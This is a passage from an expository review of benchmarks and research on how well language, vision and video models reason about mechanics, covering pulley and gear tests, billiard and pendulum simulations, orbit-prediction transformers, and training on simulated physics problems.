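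That is a lot to conclude from 155 questions across six areas, or about 26 per area. An overall statistical test also found no significant difference between the models' scores in the six areas. The paper contradicts itself on gears, too. The main text puts the models' gear scores close to chance, but the appendix calls their judgments about gears and belts highly accurate and explains that gears should be easy because a model can reduce them to a few logical rules.

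Newer models have caught up with people on questions like those in MechBench, which comes from a larger set called CoreCognition. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) reports that people scored 87.7 percent on the mechanical reasoning questions in that set, GPT-4o 77.5 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max 86.2. Weaker models therefore accounted for much of the low average across the 26 models. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.4 percent for GPT-5, 84.2 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89.6 for ByteDance's Seed-1.6.

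Cai and colleagues also told the models to reason step by step, and scored the answers on a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.9 and GPT-5 82.4, compared with 80.7 for people. These scores are not exactly comparable, because the models had to answer each question with the options in every order, while people answered once. Some of the questions may also have been in the newer models' training data. Even so, MechBench no longer supports the claim that leading models fail at simple pulleys and gears.

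The same models did worse on CoreCognition's intuitive physics questions, where GPT-5 scored 75.8 percent and people scored 91.5 percent. Textbooks explain the rules for gears and pulleys in words, but they contain much less about the physics anyone can see at a glance. That would explain why the models did worse on the intuitive questions, though Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

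Image generators can now get some gear problems right too. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports a trial with three meshing gears of 10, 20 and 40 teeth, each with one red tooth pointing straight up. The smallest gear makes a full turn, so the middle one makes half a turn and the largest a quarter. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 drew all three red teeth in the right places, but another generator, Seedream, did not. This was a single trial, and *GenOlympiad* warns that tasks like it are weak tests of an image generator, because a language model can work out the final positions and give the generator a simple description of them. An answer reached that way is still evidence of some knowledge about gears, but it shows only an ability to calculate with gear ratios, not to picture the gears turning.

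### Counting pulleys instead of tracing the rope

A model can score well on pulley problems by simply counting the pulleys. In a block and tackle, one rope runs back and forth between pulleys that hang from a beam and pulleys that rise with the load. Without friction, the mechanical advantage equals the number of rope sections that hold up the load. The usual arrangements with one, two, three and four pulleys have advantages of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the pulley count gives the right answer for each of them.

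Adding a pulley fixed to the wall, so that the person can pull sideways instead of down, raises the pulley count by one. The mechanical advantage doesn't change, because the same number of rope sections hold up the load. If a test contains the four original systems and the same four with the extra pulley, counting pulleys gives the exact answer for only four of the eight, but its answers correlate with the true values at 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. A researcher who looked only at the correlation might well decide that the model understands pulleys. Counting also fails if the rope is untied from the load, because the system can no longer lift anything but the count stays the same.

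Robertson and Wolff designed their 2025 pulley study to detect this. They tested GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 with vision, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, all now old models. The models received each diagram as code in TikZ, a text language for technical drawings, and saw no pictures, so none of their mistakes came from misreading an image.

In the first experiment, the models had to state the mechanical advantage of 810 diagrams, with five attempts at each. The true values ran from 1 to 5. Robertson and Wolff varied the rope thickness, pulley size and ceiling height, and added pulleys that only redirect the rope and parts that belonged to no system. The models got between 23.1 and 26.1 percent exactly right, compared with 20 percent for guessing. GPT-4o scored highest.

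The models' wrong answers followed a pattern. The true mechanical advantage accounted for 42 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's average estimates, and for between 4 and 18 percent in the other three models. Robertson and Wolff then tested statistically which features of a diagram drove the estimates. On a common scale, the number of pulleys had a weight of 0.46 in GPT-4o's answers and the true advantage a weight of 0.14. For the other models, the weight of the true advantage was close to zero once the number of pulleys was accounted for. The models mostly ignored the ceiling and the rope's thickness, and they counted only the pulleys that were part of the system, not the stray ones. They therefore had some knowledge of pulleys, because they knew which ones to count, but they hardly traced the rope.

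In the second experiment, Robertson and Wolff paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts in random positions and asked the models which had the greater mechanical advantage. The models chose the working system 80.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Claude 3 Opus scored 92.0 percent and GPT-4o scored 71.3 percent. The models often gave wrong explanations for correct choices. GPT-4 justified one by saying the system had more pulleys, although both had three.

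The third experiment replaced the jumbled system with one whose rope ran neatly over the pulleys but passed no force to the weight when pulled. Both systems in a pair had the same number of pulleys, so a model could not identify the working one by counting them. GPT-4o picked the working system in 55.3 percent of trials and Claude 3 Opus in 46.3 percent. Each pair also appeared with left and right swapped. A model that recognised the working system should have picked it on either side, but neither model did so consistently.

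Together, the three experiments show that these models could tell an orderly system from a jumble of parts and recognize that more pulleys usually mean more mechanical advantage, but could not trace a force from the hand to the load. The study leaves open whether later models, which companies train to reason at length before answering, still have this weakness.

### A test that employers use

Employers use the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test to assess applicants for mechanical jobs. Ansah, Banerjee and Ghimire (2025), in *Evaluation of Small Vision-Language Models on Qualitative Mechanical Problems*, gave two small models 30 practice problems in the style of this test. Google's Gemma-3, with 4 billion parameters, got 11 right, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion, got 14. If every problem had three options, guessing would get about 10 right. Only some of the problems are about mechanics;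 others cover heat, sound and water pressure.

The value of the study lies less in the scores than in the written reasoning, which Ansah and colleagues read and sorted. In one problem a middle gear drives two small gears of equal size, one on each side. The small gear on the left shares its axle with a larger wheel, A. The small gear on the right is B. The question is whether A or B turns faster. Where gears mesh, their rims move at the same speed $v$, and a gear of radius $r$ turns at the rate

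$$\omega = \frac{v}{r}$$

Both small gears have the same $v$ and the same $r$, so they turn equally fast. A turns at the same rate as the small gear on its axle, so A and B also turn at the same rate. Both models chose B on the grounds that smaller gears turn faster. That rule is correct for two gears that mesh, but A and B do not touch.

A model can also reach a right answer through a shortcut. In another problem, a river turns three water wheels while a pipe drops water on each of them at a different point. The third wheel turns fastest because it is the only one on which the falling water pushes in the same direction as the river. Qwen chose that wheel, but its explanation was that the water there had fallen further and picked up more speed. Two of one model's 11 right answers and two of the other's 14 came with faulty reasoning.

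### Balance, forces and collisions

Several tests from 2026 include stronger models. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pairs films of simple tabletop experiments with two-dimensional simulations. Its questions cover an object's centre of mass (the point about which its weight balances), whether a loaded lever balances, and inertia, such as what happens to an object when somebody whips away the paper underneath it. Guessing scores about 25 percent. The scores of four of the 22 models are given below.

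| Model | Centre of mass | Lever | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| o4-mini | 52.5% | 57.1% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 66.7% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.5% | 61.9% | 50.0% |

These leading models from 2025 had uneven results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which matched people on CoreCognition, barely beat guessing on inertia. The percentages move in steps of about 2.5 points, which implies about 40 questions per column, so a ten-point difference between two models means little. The inertia questions also mix an easy task with a harder one. GPT-5 scored 95 percent on judging whether an object would stay stable and 60 percent on predicting where it would end up.

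In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on physical quantities in realistic scenes. They reconstructed real places in 3D from photographs, dropped scanned household objects into them and used a simulator to compute the forces and collisions. From the results they generated 141,000 questions with four options each. They tested 54 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and ran GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 on a smaller selection of the questions. The two commercial models scored highest. Among the largest models from each family, most scored between 25 and 35 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

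Much of this difficulty has little to do with mechanics. On average the models named an object's material correctly 42.6 percent of the time, but for properties such as density and stiffness they scored between 23.6 and 34.0 percent. Few people could choose a teddy bear's stiffness from four numbers by looking at it, though Cavada and colleagues did not test people. The answers counted as correct are also partly guesswork, because a vision-language model suggested the range of physical properties for each object.

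Their questions about collisions and contact are closer to mechanics. The strongest open-weight models scored 16 points higher than the weakest in mechanics, compared with 20 to 50 points higher in areas such as spatial layout and camera viewpoint. Scores on common benchmarks for vision-language models also correlated only weakly with scores in mechanics (0.36, against 0.72 for spatial layout). Improving general visual skill seems to improve models' judgment of forces only modestly.

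For collisions alone, the most detailed results come from a simulated billiard table. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BilliardPhys-Bench*, show a model seven numbered balls, with an arrow for the direction of the white ball and a figure for its speed. The prompt supplies the physics. Collisions lose no energy, and a ball that starts at speed $v_0$ stops after a distance

$$s_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v_0^2}{2\mu g}$$

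where $g$ is 9.8 and the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.002. A ball that starts at 0.2 metres per second would roll for about 1.02 metres, half the length of the table. The model has to say which balls the white ball will hit within one to five seconds, which walls it will hit, and where every ball will be at the end.

GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set of walls in 90.3 percent of cases. On collisions between balls, it scored 74.4 percent and GPT-5.4-Pro scored 78.0 percent. Both models predicted ball positions to within one ball's radius with close to 90 percent accuracy after one second and above 60 percent after five. Accuracy fell with time for most models, as expected, since a small error in a starting angle grows with every bounce. Wang and colleagues collected no human scores, but probably few people could give the coordinates of seven balls five seconds ahead.

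On the same test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 placed balls well (77.9 percent after one second) but scored only 20.0 percent on collisions, and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues call this "stasis bias", a tendency to predict no collisions when the outcome is hard to work out. The high position scores are consistent with this bias. If the white ball hits nothing, a model can place six of the seven balls correctly by leaving them where they are, which would earn 86 percent if each ball is scored separately.

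Roughly half of the scenes contain no collision, so a model that always answered "no" should score about 50 percent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored far below that on collisions, so something else must have lowered their scores, perhaps the format of their answers or a scoring method that leaves out the scenes without collisions.

### Misreading the picture or misapplying the physics

Simulated practice problems in text could help a model that misapplies the physics but not one that misreads the picture, so how common each error is matters when planning such training.

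Some errors clearly come from misreading the picture. Mak and colleagues found that models often misread the small labels giving the masses on a lever and then compared the wrong torques. In a MechBench question about a pendulum, the picture marked three points on half of its swing, from the highest to the lowest. The model took the first and third points for the ends of a full swing and the second for the bottom, so the rest of its answer made no sense.

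Another result from *PhysicsMind* supports the same conclusion. Mak and colleagues asked their centre-of-mass questions about real videos and matching simulations. GPT-5 scored 70 percent on the real videos and 35 percent on the simulated ones, o4-mini fell from 52.5 to 27.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50 to 32.5. The law of balance is the same in both, so the change in appearance must have caused most of the drop. Some open-weight models did slightly better on the simulations. The numbers of questions are again small, but GPT-5's 35-point drop is too large to put down to chance.

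Misapplied physics is just as easy to find. One model in MechBench identified a stool's splayed legs and wider base, and concluded that the stool was more likely to tip over. *Is Better Teacher Supervision Enough?* (2026) describes a row of three gears in which the right-hand one turns anticlockwise. A model trained to imitate a stronger one read the arrow correctly and reversed the direction for the middle gear, but did not reverse it again for the third. In *PhysicsMind*, some models compared the masses on the left and right without checking whether the objects were on the lever.

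Ansah and colleagues attributed 12 of Gemma's 19 wrong answers to flawed reasoning and 7 to a missed detail in the picture. For Qwen, the split was 10 and 6. These counts rely on the models' written reasoning, which may have little to do with how a model reached its choice, as GPT-4's remark about the pulleys shows. The counts also cover only two models, both far smaller than the leading ones.

*MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) avoids the problem by describing 18 mechanical, electrical and thermal mechanisms entirely in text. The prompt includes the laws that govern each part, and the model has to work out which states are possible, what must follow from a change, or whether a repair is safe. GPT-5.5 answered 60.9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 32.2 percent for OpenAI's older o3 and 5.2 percent for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5's score fell from 76.1 percent on the least complex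 quarter of the questions to 38.0 percent on the most complex quarter.

Even a strong model fails when there is nothing to misread. The models were also given the laws, so ignorance of physics doesn't explain the failures either. One of the printed examples involves 3,888 possible changes of state, and the models had no tools to keep track of them. An engineer would use a computer for a problem of that size. The harder questions in *MechReasoner* mostly measure the ability to apply known rules many times without a mistake.

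A model may also answer without using the picture. Cavada and colleagues blacked out the object each question was about and retested 31 models. Twelve improved, most of them among the larger models. A model can guess the mass of a board game from its name, and for these twelve, such guesses were more reliable than what they inferred from the image. Telling the models an object's approximate mass raised nearly all of their scores, but Cavada and colleagues note that the hint may have helped the models guess rather than reason.

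The most useful evidence on why current models fail comes from comparing two settings of the same model. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Pro has the same base model as GPT-5.4 but reasons more deeply. Given the same pictures and prompts, it scored 78.0 percent on collisions, against 15.7 percent for the ordinary setting. It produced about eight times as much text, most of it hidden reasoning. The true gain is smaller if badly formatted answers account for part of the lower score. Even so, it seems unlikely that a model that could not read the table, or did not know how balls rebound, could improve that much just by reasoning for longer.

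The evidence therefore suggests that small and older models fail mainly by misapplying rules, and pulley counting is the best-documented case. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 know the rules for simple mechanisms. Their errors come more from fine detail in pictures, long chains of steps and quantities missing from the picture.

These results will probably be outdated soon too, since *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) finds that larger and newer open-weight models do better on engineering mechanics. A training method that raises a small model's score from 40 to 50 percent may teach it only what larger models can already do. Since extra reasoning alone can raise a score by tens of points, a fair comparison has to allow the model the same amount of reasoning before and after training.

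## Whether models trained on simulated motion learn the law or only the pattern

A model that correctly predicts where a planet will be next week may have learned the law of gravity, or only that planets travel in ellipses. Simulated motion is useful for telling these apart because researchers wrote the law into the simulator and can check whether the model learned it.

### Two ways to continue an orbit

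In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the line from sun to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. An astronomer can use these rules to extend an orbit without calculating any forces, by fitting an ellipse to the recorded positions and moving the planet further along it.

Isaac Newton's way is to compute the sun's pull at each moment and let it bend the path. If $r(t)$ is the planet's position, $a$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ a short time step, the positions just after and just before the present are approximately

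$$r(t \pm \Delta t) = r(t) \pm v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2} a\,\Delta t^2$$

Adding the two versions cancels the velocity $v$ and leaves

$$r(t+\Delta t) = 2r(t) - r(t-\Delta t) + a\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms on the right repeat the last step in a straight line, and the third adds the bend that gravity causes. Gravity depends only on where the planet is now. The acceleration is $GM/|r|^2$ towards the sun, where $GM$ is the sun's mass times the gravitational constant. If $GM$ is known, the two most recent positions are therefore enough to predict the next one.

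In a circular orbit of radius 1 with $GM = 1$ and a time step of 0.2, a planet now at (1, 0) was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step ago. Repeating the last step would put it at (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration is (−1, 0), which multiplied by the square of the time step shifts the first coordinate by −0.04. The formula therefore gives (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987).

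An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions and a calculation from Newton's law both work for an undisturbed orbit. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the ellipse would still give the old orbit, while Newton's law, with the new mass put in, would show a planet on a circular orbit leaving for good. Newton's law also covers moons and cannonballs, which an ellipse fitted to Mars can't describe. Anyone who trains a model on simulator records so that it can handle unfamiliar machines is hoping it will learn something like Newton's law.

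### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network learns the law or only the pattern. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and wrote each one out as a long sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next item in the sequence. The model had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and its training data contained no text.

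The model became very good at predicting orbits. On systems it had not seen, its squared error in predicting one step ahead was about one six-thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet does not move, and it could predict an orbit accurately for a hundred steps.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the model generalises when it learns a new task from little data. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and it determines everything else. The researchers made 100 datasets, each with 100 examples labelled with a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. If the model had organised its knowledge around the state, each copy should have given nearly the same answer for two moments with nearly the same state. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for such moments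 and similar answers for moments with very different states.

A more direct test used the force itself. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet of our own solar system, and gave it the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on what the model predicted. The true law is

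$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of systems, which the paper calls a galaxy, the search returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. For another it returned $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Five galaxies gave five formulas, all nonsensical. A simple comparison method that received the true state instead of the sequence of positions led to the correct law in all five.

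The five formulas show that the model's predictions follow no simple law, which is a serious failing, but they don't show that the model contains five laws. All five describe the predictions of a single fine-tuned model on different random samples of points, and a search program given erratic numbers will probably return a different odd formula each time.

The test of force size was also harder than it looks. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass, because a light planet and a heavy one follow the same path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled moments from each test system in the training data, whereas they gave the comparison method the masses themselves. The test on our solar system avoids the problem because they rescaled the forces separately for each planet, and the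 model still did badly.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead of the law. Models trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal moves. When researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors but frequently allowed the same legal next moves as the true board. The models had kept enough of the position to do the task they were trained on. This partial knowledge was still useful, since a transformer trained on Othello games learned to judge which player had more pieces with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for an identical network without that training.

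### Bins, noise and a short memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. The network started with a random list of numbers for each symbol, so bin 3,500 was initially no more like bin 3,501 than like bin 12. It had to learn from examples which bins were neighbours.

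The trained model only partly learned where the bins lie in space. Liu and colleagues used a linear fit to predict each bin's true coordinate from the numbers the model uses to represent it. The fit accounted for about 86% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.86), but when they plotted a circular orbit as the model represented it, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A model that cannot place two points accurately cannot compute the distance between them, let alone the inverse square of that distance.

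More data helps with this, but more bins hurt. In small experiments on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variation followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the map about 2.5 times worse, and repairing the damage takes about 2.2 times as much data.

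The bins are also coarse compared with the effect of gravity. Each is 0.0143 astronomical units wide, where one unit is the Earth's distance from the sun. Over one week, the shorter of the two time steps in the data, the sun's pull shifts the Earth about 0.0145 units from where it would be if it had repeated the previous week's step. That shift is about the width of one bin, and it is much smaller for planets further out. A model can hardly infer a force from a few positions rounded this coarsely. Fitting a curve through a long history averages out the rounding errors, so this encoding favours Kepler's method.

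Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had also tried this and found that bins worked better. With plain coordinates, small errors fed back into the next prediction and grew until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates beat bins at every dataset size tested.

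The improved model still did not work the way Newton's mechanics does. When the model was given the last 100 positions, a probe of its activations recovered the dimensions and direction of the ellipse with an R-squared of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues restricted the model to the last two positions, the probe recovered the force with an R-squared of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

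This is because a model given only $r(t)$ and $r(t-\Delta t)$ can compute the first two terms of the update formula by simple arithmetic, so it only has to learn $a\,\Delta t^2$. Liu and colleagues knew to limit the history to two positions because they already knew Newton's law. That limit removed nearly every other way for the model to predict well.

Their simulations also gave every star the same mass. In the data that Vafa and colleagues used, the star's mass varied tenfold. Two positions reveal the planet's speed, but a model would need at least a third to work out how hard the star pulls. The short-memory model therefore learned the force around a star of one particular mass, which is much less than the law of gravity. But it does show that an ordinary transformer can learn to compute a force from positions alone, which the earlier result had put in doubt.

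The long-memory model, which fits ellipses as Kepler did, predicted more accurately, so someone choosing between the two models on prediction error alone would pick it.

### Finding a force inside a model and finding that the model uses it

Another reply attributes the failure to fine-tuning. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and probed the model before fine-tuning. The probe recovered the inverse-square pattern of the force, with a correlation above 0.9 even on systems outside the training range. After fine-tuning of the kind Vafa and colleagues used, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. Fine-tuning had led the model to discard quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and to rely on constants such as mass. Internò and colleagues found the opposite error in simulations of exploding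 stars, where a model that had not learned the physics beforehand scored high after fine-tuning.

If they are right, the orbit model had learned more than Vafa and colleagues concluded. That knowledge would still be of little practical use, because companies adapt models by fine-tuning them, and it disappears as soon as the model learns a related task. A gentler method of adaptation might preserve it.

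A probe can also read information that a model does not use. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum from its current angle and speed. A probe read the pendulum's energy from the network's activations perfectly. They then replaced that energy value with one from a different swing and let the network finish its prediction. If the network used energy, the prediction should have shifted with the new value, but the correlation between the two was −0.01. When they trained an output on the same activations to give the highest point of the swing, which depends directly on energy, the correlation was 0.97.

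The pendulum network could predict the next state without computing energy, because angle and speed already determine it. Force is different, because a model cannot predict a planet's next position from the last two without computing something equivalent to acceleration. The force readings in the short-memory orbit model therefore probably reflect what it computes, although Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not check by overwriting the model's internal values. The force readings in a model given a long history are less convincing.

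Liao and Cao also compared networks from which a probe could read the relevant quantity perfectly. The networks that used the quantity more did better outside their training range, with a correlation of 0.97. The probe scores couldn't be used to predict this difference because they were all the same. Their intervention changes one direction in the activations at a time, so it can miss a quantity that the network stores in several places, and most of the networks were tiny. But the experiment gives a good reason to test a model with an intervention before accepting that it has learned a law.

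### Simulated balls outside the training range

The same issue arises with video models, which work with pixels instead of coordinates. The best-known early study is *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a two-dimensional simulator to make videos of a ball rolling at constant speed, a ball falling in an arc, and two balls colliding, and trained video generators on them from scratch. They gave the generators the first three frames of a video and had them produce the rest, then measured how fast the balls moved in the generated video.

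A large model trained on three million videos had an average error of 0.012 for a ball rolling at a speed within the training range. This was close to the lowest error the method could measure, since even perfect videos produced an error of 0.010. For sizes and speeds outside the range, the model's error rose to 0.427. More data didn't consistently help. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and three million videos, respectively.

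A ball rolling at constant speed follows one of the simplest laws of motion, which is that it keeps the same speed and direction. Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, but none in between. When the opening frames showed a ball at an in-between speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down to resemble one from the training set. When they narrowed the gap, the model generated the missing speeds correctly. In another test, the training videos showed only fast balls, some rolling left and some right. When the opening frames showed a slow ball rolling right, the generated ball sometimes reversed after the third frame and rolled left.

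Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalisation, meaning that the model finds the most similar training example and imitates it. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a red ball, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests of this kind. They found that colour mattered most to similarity, followed by size, speed and then shape.

The study also found that a model can recombine events it has seen, even if it cannot extrapolate a speed. In a busier simulator, each scene combined four out of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and balls. A model trained on six of the combinations produced physically wrong videos for 67 percent of scenes with new combinations, according to human judges. With 60 combinations in training, the figure fell to 10 percent. The amount of data also grew tenfold, but performance on familiar combinations barely changed, so the improvement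 probably came mostly from the added variety.

Later work on models trained in this way mostly agrees. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested a video model that also receives actions, such as a push on a cube. The model did well on situations like those in training and consistently worse on others, such as scenes with four or more cubes, which was more than it had seen in training. Performance dropped most for cloth and for jointed arms with many moving parts. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws.

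Videos or trajectories that each look fine can still be wrong as a set. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (Nishi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that models can produce plausible single trajectories while the spread of a quantity such as energy across all of them is wrong. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so if a model generates half its balls at 0.7 metres per second and half at 1.3, when all should move at 1.0, the average speed is right but the average kinetic energy is 9 percent too high.

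### Pretrained video models do better, except at impacts

Kang and colleagues trained their generators from scratch so that earlier training could not explain the results. Real video models are first trained on an enormous amount of footage, and Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) that this pretraining changes the results. They fine-tuned six pretrained video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training rewarded only correct images and had no term for obeying a physical law.

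A pendulum offers a good test because its simplest law is slightly wrong. For small swings the period is constant, but a wide swing takes longer. If $T_0$ is the period of a small swing and $\theta$ the largest angle in radians, then

$$T \approx T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16}\right)$$

A pendulum's period grows by about 7 percent as its swing widens from 10 to 60 degrees. Only 1 percent of the two-second segments in the training videos included a swing beyond 45 degrees. Yet after seeing two seconds of a wide swing, five of the six models continued it with a period that increased with the width of the swing by roughly the right amount. To check whether the models were copying the rhythm they had just seen, Li and colleagues replaced those two seconds with a false swing whose period did not depend on its width. The period in the models' continuations still increased with width, though slightly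 less than before.

Given a single still frame of the lamp held out at 60 degrees, only Wan got the lengthening right, in three runs out of four. Hunyuan left the lamp hanging in mid-air, but not because it hadn't learned gravity. A still frame shows where the lamp is but not how fast it is moving, so a model that has learned the law of the pendulum can still fail because it has the wrong starting speed. An orbit model needs two positions for the same reason.

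The models also stayed fairly accurate outside the training range, where Kang and colleagues' models had failed. The training pendulums had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. In Wan's videos of lamps at 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the swing periods implied lengths with a median error of at most 6.3 percent. A model that only copied the nearest training example would have been off by at least 14 percent.

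Li and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the same videos. On cases like those in training, these models had about half of Wan's error. They also learned the lengthening period when given two seconds of motion. But with new lengths they often fell back towards the training range, and they merged three lamps into one because every training video had one lamp in the middle. As before, the models that predicted familiar cases better did worse on unfamiliar ones. Pretraining seems to explain the difference, but the models trained from scratch were also far smaller than Wan in total, so size may account for some of it.

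The adapted models still don't reproduce impacts accurately. Li and colleagues trained Wan on a block that rocks on its base and loses some of its speed each time it hits the floor. The generated block lost less than a third of the speed it should have lost. Unlike a swing, which follows its law throughout the video, an impact is over almost at once.

*The Latent Clock* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this weakness to the way video models encode time, much as Liu and colleagues traced the orbit model's trouble to bins. Most video models compress each group of four to eight frames into a single unit. A collision lasts a few milliseconds, while one unit covers 167 to 500 milliseconds. Given the first frame of a ball about to fall, Wan2.2 and another model, LTX-Video, produced no accurate bounces in 224 attempts.

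To isolate the cause, Fu and colleagues trained their own generators on simulated collisions and changed only the number of frames in a group. With one frame per group, 30.2 percent of collisions failed, and with eight, 66.0 percent did. The failure rate rose with the number of ball widths the ball travels during one group. For example, a ball 16 pixels wide moving at 60 pixels per second travels its own width in eight frames at 30 frames per second. When the researchers placed more frames around the moment of collision and also trained the encoder to preserve the speed after the bounce, failures fell from 28.1 to 4.8 percent. This method has to estimate when the collision will happen before it can place the frames. Encoding also explains only part of the failures, because nearly a third of collisions failed even without grouping.

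Another remedy is to build some mechanics into the model. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares a model based on V-JEPA 2 with a version that contains learned equations of motion. Both were trained to predict one step ahead, then tested on predicting 400 steps. The equations reduced the typical error in the angle from about 65 degrees to under 3 for a damped pendulum, and from about 50 to 13 for an undamped one. As with the two-position orbit model, the gain depended on someone already knowing what form the answer should take.

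### From orbit models to large language models

The orbit transformers were trained without physics books, whereas a large language model has been trained on thousands and can state Newton's law of gravity when asked. It is unclear whether such a model will apply the law to a sequence of numbers when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Vafa and colleagues tested this on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun. It was given the force at ten of them, described only as an "outcome", and had to fill in the rest. In the published example, one known point has a squared distance of about 728 and an outcome of 0.0000291. At the last position the squared distance is about 657, so the inverse-square law gives 0.0000291 × 728 / 657, or about 0.0000322. The calculation is simple for anyone who suspects gravity, but most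 of the models' answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and the models are now old, so it shows little more than that knowing a law does not guarantee recognising where it applies, and stronger models may well pass.

The problem with bins applies only partly to language models. They also break numbers into symbols, and Liu and colleagues suggest that their finding may matter wherever training does this. But in ordinary text 26.08 and 26.09 share most of their digits, while the symbols for two neighbouring bins have nothing in common. Language models have also been trained on numbers in millions of other settings before they are trained on any trajectories.

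Song and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B forecast the motion of masses on springs better when given a longer history, and that its activations correlated with energy. This is evidence that language models pick up physical regularities from numbers, but it is at least as consistent with a Keplerian model, which fits the whole curve, as with a Newtonian one, which computes the force at each moment. Liu and colleagues' ellipse-fitting model also improved with a longer history. In an orbit, energy determines the length of the ellipse, so a good curve-fitter would be expected to compute something like it.

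What a model learns from simulator training depends largely on what it has to predict. The orbit results are evidence mainly against training on raw logs of motion, where a model can score perfectly by continuing the curve. Prabhudesai and colleagues instead turn their logs into questions, and a model cannot work out the tension in a string by continuing a curve. Liao and Cao's pendulum results suggest that a model is more likely to use a quantity when the training task depends on it. Based on the video studies, simulating scenes that combine gears, ropes and slopes in new ways will probably help more than simulating further variations on a single kind of scene.

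## Whether simulated problems improve answers to real written physics problems

In April 2026, Prabhudesai and colleagues published the most direct test of this question so far. They trained language models on questions about simulated scenes, without any human-written physics problems, and then tested them on problems from olympiads, entrance exams and textbooks. Scores rose on every test, but it is less clear how much of the rise comes from a better grasp of mechanics.

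### From a random scene to an exam question

Their method, Sim2Reason, builds scenes in a simple description language that the researchers designed. The language groups bodies such as blocks and pulleys into ready-made parts called entities, and the program connects randomly chosen entities to make a scene. It can put a block on a prism, but not the reverse. The researchers also chose which properties the program varies. Changing the mass of a hanging block changes how the system moves, while lengthening a string usually makes no difference.

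A scene with two blocks is simple enough to work by hand. A 3 kg block and a 1 kg block hang from the ends of a string that runs over a pulley without mass or friction. Gravity pulls on them with 29.4 and 9.8 newtons. The difference, 19.6 newtons, has to accelerate both blocks, 4 kg in all, so the acceleration is

$$a = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,g = \frac{3 - 1}{3 + 1} \times 9.8 = 4.9 \text{ m/s}^2$$

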